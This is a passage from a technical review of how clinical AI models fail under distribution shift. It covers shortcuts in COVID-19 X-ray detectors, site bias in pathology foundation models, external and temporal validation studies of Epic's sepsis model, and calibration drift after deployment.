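The method blends the comparison image into the patient's image and measures how strongly the output responds to a given pixel at different stages of the blend. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted laterality markers, the corners of the image and the diaphragm, which radiologists do not routinely use to assess COVID-19.

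A saliency map shows where a clue is but not what it is. Brightly coloured lungs might mean that the network is responding to inflammation or to the image texture of a particular scanner, and most regions of a chest X-ray can reveal which hospital took it. A few reassuring maps are therefore weak evidence that a model is sound. Janizek said in a 2021 interview with his university department, the Allen School, that a model can seem to behave well on a handful of X-rays and that the problems become clear only across many.

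DeGrave and colleagues also trained a generative adversarial network to redraw negative X-rays so that they looked positive, and the reverse. To make an X-ray look positive, the network made the lungs cloudier, which is a real sign of the disease, but it also changed the markers and the edges of the image. The COVID-19 detectors reliably assigned the redrawn images to the new class. This shows that the redrawing changed most of the features the detectors used, but not how much they relied on the lungs and how much on the markers.

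Editing one feature at a time separates its effect from those of other features. The researchers swapped the laterality markers between a positive and a negative image. With the positive image's marker, the negative image's predicted probability of COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to about 50%. When they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size instead, only four had a larger effect. The positive image's score fell more with the marker swap than with any random patch, though the network still gave that patient a 99% chance of having the disease. A single pair of images is little evidence of how much the marker matters on average, but the result is hard to explain unless the network was using the marker.

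Testing at another hospital does not catch every shortcut, because some shortcuts also work there. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam about as well in outside images as in images from the training sources. If either is correlated with COVID-19 in both places, it raises the external score too. They conclude that only a minority of their models' performance came from signs of disease, which is plausible, but they did not measure the share directly. Zech and colleagues give an example that could apply at almost any hospital. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest tube, so a model can learn to detect the tube. It would then pass tests at many hospitals but miss new patients in the emergency department, who have no tube yet.

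The experiments don't show how often such models have harmed patients, because they used stored images and no doctor acted on the results. According to the Allen School, hospitals installed at least one of the COVID-19 systems, COVID-Net, but possibly only for research. DeGrave thought it safe to assume that clinical use was "rare or nonexistent", because doctors already had a laboratory test.

### Pathology and radiology models in 2025 and 2026

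Medical imaging has since moved towards foundation models, which are large networks trained on huge numbers of images, mostly without diagnoses. In pathology, such a model turns each patch of tissue into an embedding, a long list of numbers, which other developers use as input to small diagnostic models. If the embedding contains information about which hospital the tissue came from, all of these diagnostic models can use it.

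de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested ten of these models on 2,000 patches from five types of cancer and five medical centres. They chose centres that had each supplied several types of cancer, so that knowing the centre would not reveal the type. For every patch they found the 50 others with the most similar embeddings and calculated

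robustness index = (neighbours with the same cancer type) / (neighbours from the same centre).

With this mix of patches, a model that sorted only by centre would score about 0.25, and one that sorted only by cancer type would score about 4. Nine of the ten models scored below 1, and the other, Virchow2, scored 1.2. The newer Phikon-v2 scored 0.74, lower than the original Phikon's 0.84. A simple classifier using Phikon-v2's embeddings could identify the medical centre 99.3% of the time and the cancer type 83% of the time.

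The traces also caused errors. De Jong and colleagues examined cases where a classifier based on similar patches chose the wrong cancer type, and checked which centre the misleading patches came from. If the centre had no influence, a fifth of them would have come from the same centre as the patch being classified. With Phikon-v2, the closest misleading patch came from that centre more than 95% of the time. The task was artificial because the patches showed ordinary tissue, so naming the cancer type amounted to naming the organ, which a pathologist already knows. The experiment therefore shows that the centre can cause wrong answers, but it does not measure the error rate in real diagnoses.

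Later work has had similar results. Kömen and colleagues tested 20 foundation models and found robustness scores between 0.463 and 0.877, out of a maximum of 1, according to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025). Models trained on more data tended to score higher. Researchers now compare models on a shared benchmark called PathoROB, which covers 28 biological classes from 34 medical centres. It is meant to capture differences between centres in staining, scanners, surgical technique and laboratory protocol, according to *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026).

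Radiology models still perform worse on images from unfamiliar scanners. The review *Artificial Intelligence in the Detection, Characterization, and Management of Renal Masses* describes an MRI model for kidney masses that performed worse on images from other manufacturers' scanners than on those from GE scanners. This comparison doesn't show whether the model had used the scanner as a clue to the diagnosis or was just less accurate on unfamiliar images.

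### Remedies

Training on images from several hospitals probably helps a model perform better at a new one. In the pneumonia experiment, the network trained on both Mount Sinai and NIH images had a higher AUROC in Indiana (0.815) than the networks trained on either alone (0.756 and 0.725), though Indiana had so few cases that the difference could be chance. But if the pooled hospitals differ in disease prevalence, the model can predict disease partly by recognizing the hospital, which inflates its score on the pooled data. Balancing prevalence across the hospitals removes this shortcut, but it requires developers to discard or down-weight many of their images.

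Balancing is impossible when every positive case comes from one source, as in the COVID-19 datasets, and the only real solution is to collect better data. DeGrave and colleagues point out that algorithms that remove information about the source also fail there, because source and diagnosis coincide perfectly, so removing one removes the other.

Removing a known clue can work where the overlap is only partial. Janizek and Erion (2020), in *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs*, trained a pneumonia model to ignore whether the X-ray beam had passed through the patient from front to back or back to front. It performed better on patients from an outside hospital than a standard model and earlier methods for handling such clues. However, the developers had to know in advance which clue to remove. Cropping images to the relevant part of the body,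 as in the Adelaide hip model, needs less foresight because it removes whatever lies at the edges, but it leaves scanner texture in the remaining area.

Pathologists can try to make images from different centres more alike. Stain normalisation recolours each slide to a common standard, and batch correction adjusts the embeddings so that those from different centres match statistically. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* reports that Kömen and colleagues combined the two and still found that performance dropped between centres. This is not very surprising, because centres differ in more than colour.

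Retraining the foundation models has had more success. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) describes extra training that raised the PathoROB score of every model tested by 0.048 to 0.366. The scores levelled off near 0.9, and the models that started lowest tended to gain most. On one of the benchmark's three datasets, however, the training left patches of the same class slightly less tightly grouped for every model. These are the best figures so far for removing site information from pathology models, but they measure how embeddings are arranged, so a hospital would still need to check the diagnoses built on them.

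A correction for shortcuts that works on the development data may not work on data from elsewhere. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied this with shortcuts based on age, sex and race, which models can also detect from an X-ray. They trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from a Boston hospital, some in the standard way and some with methods meant to remove shortcuts or improve generalisation. They measured each model's fairness gap, the difference between two groups of patients in how often the model misses disease. For an enlarged heart, the standard models had a gap of about 20 percentage points between patients over 80 and those aged 18 to 40. Several corrections closed this gap with almost no loss of AUROC.

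The researchers then tested the models on X-rays from other parts of the United States and from Spain and Vietnam. Models with a higher AUROC in Boston generally had a higher AUROC elsewhere too, but fairness was much less predictable. In five of the 16 combinations of diagnosis and patient group, models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. The link was weak in three more, and fairness carried over reasonably well in the remaining eight. In the study's 2023 preprint, Yang and colleagues describe a model trained on Stanford X-rays that wrongly cleared sick men and sick women about equally often. On the Boston images, that error rate rose by 0.8 points for men and 3.9 points for women.

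Choosing the model with the smallest gap between groups on the original data was therefore a poor way to get a small gap on outside data. On average over 42 outside tests, it worked better to choose the model whose embeddings contained the least information about the patient's age, sex or race. This fits the pathology results, where the aim is also to remove the clue, not just offset its effect on one dataset. But sex and age can be genuine causes of disease, so a model that ignored them entirely would lose useful information. In some cases, closing the gap in missed disease also made calibration less equal between groups. Yang and colleagues recommend that hospitals keep checking each model's performance, overall and by group, for as long as they use it.

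## Studies comparing random, temporal, external and prospective tests

In the X-ray experiments, models lost accuracy when researchers moved them to a new hospital. Anyone about to release or buy a model wants to know how large that loss will be and which kind of test would reveal it.

### Four kinds of test

| Test | What stays the same | What changes | Shift it can reveal | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
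| Random held-out split | Site, period, equipment, record-keeping | Only which cases land in the test set | None | Almost nothing |
| Temporal validation | Site and source of data | Period, and with it patients, practice and equipment | Change over time, up to the date of the test | The newest data, which developers would rather train on |
| External validation | The model, and usually the use of stored data | Site, population and equipment, often also the period and the rule for who counts as ill | Differences between places, including shortcuts that work only at the original site | Data-sharing agreements and work to match inputs and labels |
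| Prospective validation | Usually the site | Period and data feed | Change over time, plus inputs that arrive late, incomplete or in another form | A live connection and months of waiting for outcomes |

Researchers usually call testing on a random split internal validation. Its score is a baseline, and the drop from it to the score on one of the other tests estimates how much the changed conditions hurt performance. But an external test normally changes many things at once. If a model built in Boston in 2015 does badly in Madrid in 2025, the cause could be the patients, the scanners, ten years of changes in medical practice or a different definition of the disease.

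Many prospective tests, including the London mammography trial, hide the model's output from staff, who might otherwise act on it and change the outcome the model was meant to predict. A test can also combine designs, for example by running a model live at several new hospitals.

### How much accuracy models lose elsewhere

In 2022, Yu, Mohajer and Eng reviewed 86 deep-learning algorithms for radiology that researchers had tested on both internal and external data. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* (Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues, 2025) reports that 81% did worse on the external data and nearly a quarter had their AUROC fall by at least 0.10.

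Suleman and colleagues looked for newer studies of CT and MRI models, published between 2022 and mid-2025, and found only six that met their criteria. They put the median loss of AUROC at about 0.03, but six studies are too few to give a typical loss, and only four of them reported AUROC for both kinds of data. They also warn of drops in specificity of up to 24 percentage points, but that figure comes from a single study, in which the specificity of a model that finds neck fractures on CT scans fell from 94% to 70% in a group of older patients. Of the three other studies that reported specificity, one found a drop of one point and two found a rise.

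The size of the loss also depends on how the developers trained the model. One of the six studies tested a detector of multiple sclerosis lesions on brain scans. When its developers added artificial lesions to the training images, AUROC was 0.95 on familiar data and 0.933 on outside data. Without the artificial lesions, AUROC on outside data was 0.836.

*Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses* (2025) reports a larger loss. Moffett, Barnett and colleagues took three models that judge whether a breast mass is malignant, all trained on the same mammograms from Duke University, and tested them on images from Emory University and the software company iCAD. AUROC fell by 0.12 on average. The Duke test set had only 78 images and the Emory set 103, so the confidence intervals overlapped and the true loss could be much smaller or larger.

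The evidence is firmer for an intermediate step, in which the models classify the edge of the mass as smooth, blurred or spiky. The main model's AUROC on that task fell from 0.95 at Duke to 0.63 at Emory and 0.70 at iCAD, too large a drop to attribute to chance. Background shortcuts don't explain the drop. Barnett and colleagues, who introduced the model in 2021, designed it to use the mass and ignore its surroundings, and Moffett and colleagues found that at every site at least 92% of its strongest responses lay inside the marked area around the mass. Labelling may explain part of the drop, since a single radiologist labelled the edges in the Duke training images, while the other two sites supplied labels from their own records.

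Other models have held up well. The Sepsis ImmunoScore, a test for a dangerous reaction to infection, had an AUROC of 0.80 in internal validation and 0.81 in external validation, according to *FDA-Authorized AI/ML Tool for Sepsis Prediction*. *Translational Applications of Retinal Biomarkers* describes a model that detects diabetic kidney disease from photographs of the retina. The model scored 0.842 internally and between 0.791 and 0.826 on outside data from 65,406 people. The paper also covers a less successful model for chronic kidney disease, whose score fell from 0.911 to 0.733 in one outside group and 0.835 in another. Models based on ordinary risk factors scored higher in those two groups, at 0.829 and 0.887, and that comparison matters more than the size of the drop to a clinic choosing between the two methods.

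### How rarely anyone runs these tests

Wang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *From assistant to collaborator*, reviewed AI for patients with kidney failure. Of 83 studies of models that learn from data, 97.6% reported internal validation, 26.5% external validation and none prospective validation. External validation was less common in studies of chronic kidney disease in general. *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction* found external tests in 21 of 169 studies (12%), and *Applications of Machine Learning for Early Diagnosis and Prognosis* reported a share below 10%.

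In the review of 169 studies, 136 had no clearly identifiable independent test set, and none had a distinct temporal validation. The lack of temporal validation is surprising, because developers who know the date of each case can keep the latest ones for testing without needing a partner hospital.

Models that get outside tests are probably not typical, and the bias could run in either direction. Developers have more reason to seek an outside test when they expect a good result, and less reason to publish a bad one, which would make the published performance losses too small. Independent teams tend to choose products that are already widely used or under suspicion, and failures are more newsworthy than successes, which could make the published losses too large.

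Developers can also inflate the internal score by using the same test cases to pick the best of several models. Part of a published drop in score would then occur even on new cases from the same hospital.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that damages the organs, and patients do better if treatment starts early. Epic Systems' record-keeping software, which more than half of US hospitals and health systems used in 2021, includes a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Epic built the first version on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83, and hundreds of hospitals adopted the model.

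*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Ötles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan in 2018 and 2019. The model's AUROC was 0.63. At an alert threshold within Epic's recommended range, it flagged 6,971 patients, of whom about 12% had sepsis. It missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients who had sepsis, or 67%.

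Epic disputed the study in a statement quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. It said the researchers had used a "hypothetical" configuration without the tuning that hospitals should do first, and had picked a low threshold suited to a rapid response team. It added that ward doctors and nurses would use a higher threshold and see fewer false alarms. This is a reasonable answer to the complaint about too many alerts, but a higher threshold would have missed even more sepsis cases. The reply also does not explain the AUROC of 0.63, because AUROC does not depend on the threshold.

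Epic also pointed to 183 patients with sepsis whom the model flagged who had not received antibiotics promptly. An alert could have helped these patients most, but the model flagged about 38 patients for each of them.

Much of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures may come from how the two sides defined sepsis and which scores they counted, rather than from Michigan's patients. Epic's developers counted a patient as having sepsis if the hospital had billed for it, and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened. The Michigan team used clinical criteria closer to the official ones and excluded scores that came after a clinician had acted. Karandeep Singh, a member of the Michigan team, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong and that the two sides had defined sepsis differently, according to University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

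The first version also used antibiotics as an input, so a patient's score could rise because a doctor already suspected an infection. In a later Michigan study that used only data from before any tests or treatment, the model did no better than chance (University of Michigan, *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection*, 2024). This problem is closer to leakage than to distribution shift, because a model that relies on doctors' suspicions would have the same weakness at the hospitals that supplied its training data.

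Distribution shift seems to explain some of the variation in performance between hospitals. In a study of more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals in one network, the Epic sepsis model's AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that the model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once. A higher rate of sepsis cannot lower AUROC by itself, so the more likely cause is that very sick patients without sepsis look much like patients who have it.

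*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) pooled the external tests of several Epic models.

| What the model predicts | Epic's AUROC | Pooled outside AUROC | Outside studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis (version 1) | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 | 3 |
| Deterioration on the ward | 0.80 | 0.79 | 7 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 | 5 |
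| Death (end-of-life index) | 0.89 | 0.76 | 3 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 | 2 |

The deterioration model matched Epic's figure on average, though individual results ranged from 0.63 to 0.85. Two of the three end-of-life studies included only cancer patients, who are harder to rank because they resemble one another. Those two studies found AUROCs of 0.71 and 0.73, compared with 0.82 in the study of older adults in general, so the choice of patients probably explains part of that shortfall. It doesn't explain the results for missed appointments, where the model scored higher among people with HIV (0.65) than among outpatients in general (0.58). Two of the three sepsis studies come from the University of Michigan, so the evidence is limited for judging a model used across the country.

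### The second version

Epic released a new version of the sepsis model in 2022 and later told Becker's Hospital Review (*Accuracy of Epic's sepsis model faces scrutiny*) that the 2021 study did not reflect its performance. The new version is a different type of model, a large set of decision trees, and hospitals can retrain it on their own patients' data. Epic reported an AUROC between 0.83 and 0.86.

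This time, testing confirmed the developer's figures. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) followed 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems just after each had switched to the new version. Its AUROC was 0.82 at Michigan, 0.85 in Oregon, 0.90 at Emory and 0.92 at MetroHealth in Cleveland. The old version, running silently on the same patients, scored between 0.65 and 0.84. The new version's AUROC was still at least 0.80 when the researchers counted only scores from before clinicians had shown any sign of suspecting sepsis.

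All four systems had tuned the model to their own patients beforehand, so the study cannot show how well it would have worked without tuning. The model's scores also mean different things at different hospitals. Michigan needed an alert threshold of 14 to catch 60% of sepsis cases, while Emory needed 37, so Michigan would have caught fewer than 60% at Emory's threshold. The Michigan result also excludes 30% of the hospital's sepsis cases, because those patients met the criteria within an hour of arrival, before they had a blood count, when the model cannot give a reliable score.

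A model's measured performance also depends on how researchers define the outcome. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, silently ran a locally trained copy of a sepsis model at nine Massachusetts hospitals and compared its scores with three standard definitions of sepsis. AUROC was 0.94 under the definition used for reporting hospital quality, 0.89 under the one most common in research and 0.85 under the one used for public health surveillance. The patients and scores were the same each time, but a difference of 0.09 between two hospitals would look like a serious loss of performance.

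About two-thirds of the visits in that study were by emergency patients who went home without being admitted, and most of these patients are easy to rank as low risk. Among patients admitted through the emergency department, AUROC was 0.75 by the research definition.

Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the new version without local tuning at three hospitals near Boston. When they represented each hospital stay by a single peak score, AUROC was 0.86. When they instead checked, for each hour of a stay, whether sepsis followed within the next eight hours, AUROC was 0.62. There were six false alerts for every true one by the first method and 24 by the second. The second method is closer to what a nurse receiving the alerts would experience, though its results depend on the choice of an eight-hour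 window.

### Separating time from the data feed

A model's new live score can differ from its old internal score both because the patients are more recent and because the data arrive by a different route. *Mind the Performance Gap* (Ötles, Oh and colleagues, 2021) separates these two causes. It studies a model that predicts which hospital patients will catch *Clostridioides difficile*, a gut infection. The developers trained the model on admissions to the University of Michigan's hospital between 2013 and 2017.

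The training data came from a research database that receives records between a day and a week after staff enter them, when much of the information is complete and corrected. A model in daily use can't wait that long. The team built a live feed with a delay of less than eight hours and ran the model silently on it from July 2020 to June 2021. Afterwards they extracted the same patients' records again from the research database. This gave them three scores:

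- 0.778 for 2019–20, from the research database
- 0.783 for 2020–21, from the research database
- 0.767 for 2020–21, from the live feed

Only the period differs between the first two, and only the route of the data differs between the last two. The total loss therefore splits into a part due to time and a part due to the feed:

0.778 − 0.767 = (0.778 − 0.783) + (0.783 − 0.767) = −0.005 + 0.016 = 0.011.

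By these figures, the model's ranking of patients did not worsen over the year, and the whole loss came from the data feed. But the uncertainty is larger than the effect. The 95% confidence interval for the total loss is wide (−0.033 to 0.056), partly because only 188 patients caught the infection in the live year.

The detailed comparison of the live feed and the research database is more convincing. Of the model's 8,070 input features, 77% differed between the two on at least one patient-day, and 20% differed on more than 1% of patient-days. When the researchers replaced the live record of patients' past medications with the research version, AUROC over the first half of the study rose from 0.769 to 0.787. No other group of features made nearly as much difference. A hospital could repair such a fault if it found one, but it can do little about a change in its patients.

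Ötles and colleagues also calculated the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome, where lower is better. It worsened from 0.163 to 0.186 with time and to 0.189 with the change of feed, so by this measure time accounted for most of the worsening. These figures are hard to interpret as calibration, however, because predicting a risk of 0.7% for every patient would have scored about 0.007. The model's outputs were therefore far from true probabilities in both years. Since almost no patients caught the infection, the change mainly means that the model's outputs had risen.

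### When held-out scores still help

A test that overstates accuracy can still rank models well. Researchers have compared image classifiers on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, for more than a decade. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new test set by following the original procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the classifiers kept almost the same order, and the better ones tended to lose slightly less. The improvement over years of testing on the same images was therefore not simply a result of choosing classifiers that suited those images.

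In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues traced most of the drop in accuracy to a statistical bias in how the new images were matched to the old ones, leaving about 3.6 points unexplained. If even a careful copy of a test set can have this kind of bias, an outside hospital's dataset, which nobody designed to match the original, can easily be harder or easier for reasons unrelated to the model.

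Miller, Taori and colleagues extended the comparison to satellite images and wildlife camera photographs in *Accuracy on the Line* (2021). Across many types of model, accuracy on data like the training data closely predicted accuracy on shifted data. Yang and colleagues also found that the AUROC of their chest X-ray models in Boston was a reasonable guide to their AUROC elsewhere, but the models' fairness in Boston did not reliably predict their fairness elsewhere.

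The pattern has exceptions. Miller and colleagues found a much weaker relation for some artificially corrupted images and for tissue slides from different hospitals, where pathology models pick up traces of the medical centre. On the same collection of slides, Teney, Lin and colleagues (2022) showed that the relation can even reverse, with models that score better on familiar hospitals doing worse on a new one. D'Amour and colleagues' 50 classifiers had nearly equal scores, so they could barely be ranked by score. Preferring a model with a clearly higher held-out score seems safe when the candidates differ in general quality, but much less safe when they may differ mainly in how much they rely on a shortcut.

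### The dispute over who should test

In *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (2023), Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues argue that no number of successful tests can settle whether a model works. Patients differ between hospitals, hospitals measure things differently, and both change over time, so a good external result shows only that the model worked in that place at that time. They still favour external validation as a way to measure how much performance varies, followed by monitoring and updating the model.

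Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023) go further in *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation*. They propose that each hospital test a model on its own patients before using it and at regular intervals afterwards. The sepsis results support this proposal well. The hospital where the first version scored 0.54 would not have learned of its low score from an average of 0.65 across hospitals, and Michigan could not have learned from any outside study to set its threshold at 14. Wong, Currey and colleagues also recommend local validation, as do Patel and colleagues.

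Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, call for independent external and prospective validation before a diagnostic model enters practice, and for surveillance afterwards. One reason to require external validation is that small hospitals have too few cases to test a model alone. In the study by Dutta and colleagues, two small hospitals together had 31 sepsis cases in five and a half months by the surveillance definition. The 95% confidence interval for AUROC there ran from 0.82 to 0.94, so a real loss of 0.05 could easily have gone unnoticed.

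Published external tests also help hospitals that have not yet bought a model. Futoma and colleagues (2021) describe administrators who must decide whether to trust a vendor's product or develop their own, and note that little research had examined what makes a model work at other sites. The 2021 Michigan study gave hundreds of hospitals a reason to check a product they were already using, which a private local test would not have done. There is a stronger case for doing both kinds of test than for relying on either alone, because hospitals can use external tests to screen out a model that works only where it was built, then use a local test to set the threshold and find faults in the data feed.

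Local tests become harder to interpret once staff can see the alerts. The research definition of sepsis depends on whether doctors order cultures and antibiotics, and an alert may prompt them to order both. A false alarm could then be recorded as sepsis, making the model look more accurate than it is. Wong, Currey and colleagues checked for this by comparing sepsis rates before and after the new version went live, and found no significant change. But all four health systems had already been using alerts from the old version, so the same effect may have raised the earlier rates too.

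## Long-term records of clinical models losing accuracy after deployment

Testing a model on a hospital's own patients measures its accuracy only at that time, but the hospital may use the model for years. EuroSCORE is a fixed model that predicts the risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues describe how it increasingly overestimated that risk across 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. The average predicted risk rose from 5.6% to 7.6%, while the share of patients who died fell from 4.1% to 2.8%. By the end of the period, EuroSCORE predicted 2.7 times as many deaths as occurred.

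### What changes in a hospital

*The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) groups the causes of shift into changes in technology, changes in population and setting, and changes in behaviour. Technology includes scanners, laboratory tests, coding systems and record software. Population and setting includes new kinds of patients, new treatments, seasons and epidemics. Behaviour includes how doctors order tests, how hospitals bill and when patients seek help. For example, after a celebrity announces a diagnosis, people with few or no symptoms may ask to be tested for it. A change in any of these groups can produce covariate, label or concept shift. The scheme works best as a checklist, because a laboratory that replaces an assay may not know which models use the results.

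In October 2015, US hospitals switched from the ninth edition of the International Classification of Diseases, which has about 13,000 codes for recording diagnoses, to the tenth, which has about 68,000. If a model raises a patient's predicted risk whenever the record contains a code from a certain group of heart diseases, it stops doing so for some patients after the switch because their new codes belong to a different group, even though they are as ill as before. An analysis of insurance claims from more than 18 million adults, cited in the supplement to Finlayson and colleagues' letter, found that the frequency of one in six diagnostic categories jumped or dropped by more than 20% at the switch.

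Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts as an Early Indicator*, looked for an effect of the switch between code editions on predictions in 239,246 admissions to a Boston hospital between 2008 and 2019. They trained a separate model for each year to predict death in hospital and tested each model on every year. Models did best on years from their own side of the switch, even though the researchers had converted codes from both editions into the same broad chapters. The death rate was stable, so label shift does not explain the pattern. Gradual change over the decade could also have divided the years into an earlier and a later group, and the admission dates are uncertain by up to a year. The change of codes is still the most likely cause, because several of the most common chapters became rarer around the time of the switch.

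The meaning of a laboratory result can change even when the test keeps the same name. Older troponin tests were positive almost only after a heart attack, but the newer high-sensitivity tests are also positive in many other conditions. A model that learned from the older tests to add a lot of risk for a positive result will now overestimate the risk of patients with those other conditions, which is an example of concept shift. Not every upgrade has a visible effect, and there was none at the two Toronto hospitals that changed their troponin test.

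Models also learn from doctors' decisions to order a test. Finlayson and colleagues cite research that found the timing of the order was more useful for prediction than the result for most laboratory tests. Suppose doctors order a lactate test only when they fear sepsis, and a model learns to predict a higher risk whenever the test appears. If the hospital then adds lactate to the standard tests for all new patients, the model will predict a higher risk for all of them. Ordering fewer tests can also make a model less accurate. Subasri and colleagues found that their mortality model's AUROC fell by 0.16 among patients with digestive diseases and 0.11 among those with tumours when one Toronto hospital cut back on D-dimer, a test for blood clots.

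Changes to billing rules can alter the recorded diagnoses that a model is trained to predict. After the US Medicare programme introduced new codes and payment categories for sepsis, the number of recorded cases of severe sepsis rose 2.8-fold almost immediately, and mortality among patients with recorded sepsis fell. Hospitals had presumably started to code milder cases. A model trained on the earlier codes would predict too few cases, even if the patients had not changed.

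### A new record system in 2008

In 2008, the Boston hospital's intensive care units replaced their record software, CareVue, with MetaVision, which stored every measurement under a new number. Heart rate, for example, moved from item 211 to item 220045. The public version of the data hides the true year of care, but Nestor, McDermott and colleagues obtained it for 21,877 intensive care stays between 2001 and 2012 for *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records* (2019). They trained models to use the first 24 hours of measurements to predict death, and retrained them for each new year on data from all earlier years.

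A random forest (a model that combines many decision trees) that used the raw item numbers as inputs had its AUROC fall by as much as 0.29 from its level in the first test year. The researchers then grouped the 181 measurements into 68 clinical concepts, so that both heart-rate numbers fed the same input. Grouping reduced the largest fall to 0.06 for the random forest and from 0.13 to 0.01 for logistic regression, but one type of neural network still lost 0.13.

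A random split would have hidden most of this decline. With raw inputs, the random forest scored 0.82 on randomly mixed years but averaged 0.76 when Nestor and colleagues tested it on each later year in turn. With grouped inputs, the scores were 0.86 and 0.85.

Yearly retraining didn't bring a quick recovery for most of the models that used raw inputs, probably because records in the old format still made up most of the training data. The exception was a network designed to handle missing values, which began to improve after about two years of new data. These models ran only on stored records. A hospital would probably notice if a live model lost all its inputs at once, but smaller changes are easier to miss. In 2004, for example, staff began recording one blood pressure measurement much more often, with no change of software.

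### Why predicted risks can fail while the ranking holds

EuroSCORE's AUROC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85, with no systematic decline, while its predicted risks moved further from actual death rates. Better anaesthesia, surgery and aftercare had probably lowered the risk for most patients and may have made surgeons more willing to operate on sicker ones. Sicker patients raised the predicted risks even as better care reduced deaths.

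To see the effect on treatment, suppose a model sorts 1,000 patients into three groups, and doctors offer a preventive treatment with unpleasant side effects to anyone whose risk is at least 10%. Years later, better general care has halved everyone's risk, but the model has not changed.

| Patients | Predicted risk | True risk now | Doctors offer treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 4% | 2% | No |
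| 300 | 12% | 6% | Yes |
| 100 | 30% | 15% | Yes |

The order of the groups has not changed, and AUROC falls only from 0.72 to 0.71. But doctors now offer the treatment to 400 patients when only 100 meet their 10% rule.

In *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury* (2017), Davis, Lasko and colleagues built seven models to predict kidney injury from 2003 admissions to US Veterans Affairs hospitals and tested them on admissions from each of the next nine years. All seven kept their ability to rank patients by risk, with an AUROC of roughly 0.75, but predicted too many cases. Over the same period, the rate of kidney injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2%. The overprediction grew steadily in the regression models but stayed small in the random forest and the neural network.

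The evidence is mixed on whether flexible models drift less than simpler ones. Davis (2017), in *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models*, the thesis behind this work, also tested models of death within 30 days, and there one form of logistic regression drifted about as little as the random forest. *From Logistic Regression to Foundation Models* (2025) describes a study of hospital readmission in which logistic regression kept a calibration slope near 1 in later periods, while tree-based models had slopes of 0.88 to 0.93. The slope does not show whether predicted risks are too high for everyone, so the two sets of results measure partly different things. A hospital can't safely decide how often to check a model based on its type alone.

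Some models lose little accuracy over time. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues, 2024) reports no significant change in AUROC over the years for kidney injury, sepsis and delirium models in several hospitals. Calibration shifted for sepsis and delirium, but not enough to change the models' clinical usefulness, which the researchers judged by weighing correct treatments against unnecessary ones.

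### Four unchanged systems, followed for up to two years

Most of these studies replayed old records through a model. *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) instead examined four systems in routine use at one large healthcare organisation. Nobody changed the models, their inputs or their alert thresholds during the 18 to 24 months of observation. The table gives each system's scores in testing before release, in its first six months of use and after that.

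| System | What it predicts | AUROC | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Transfer to intensive care within 24 hours | 0.82, 0.81, 0.78 | 1.01, 0.88, 0.71 |
| B | Sepsis | 0.80, 0.79, 0.75 | 0.99, 0.86, 0.69 |
| C | A diagnosis in outpatient clinics | 0.84, 0.83, 0.82 | 1.02, 0.93, 0.85 |
| D | A poor outcome within 30 days of a scan | 0.86, 0.83, 0.79 | 1.03, 0.95, 0.89 |

A calibration slope of 0.71 is a serious error. If System A's predictions were still right at 50%, patients with a predicted risk of 90% would have an actual risk of about 83%, and those with a predicted risk of 10% would have about 17%. Kopanitsa concludes that calibration fails earlier and more consistently than ranking. That fits Systems A and B, whose AUROC had hardly changed after six months. It fits System D less well, because its AUROC had already dropped by 0.03 by then and later fell further than any other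 system's.

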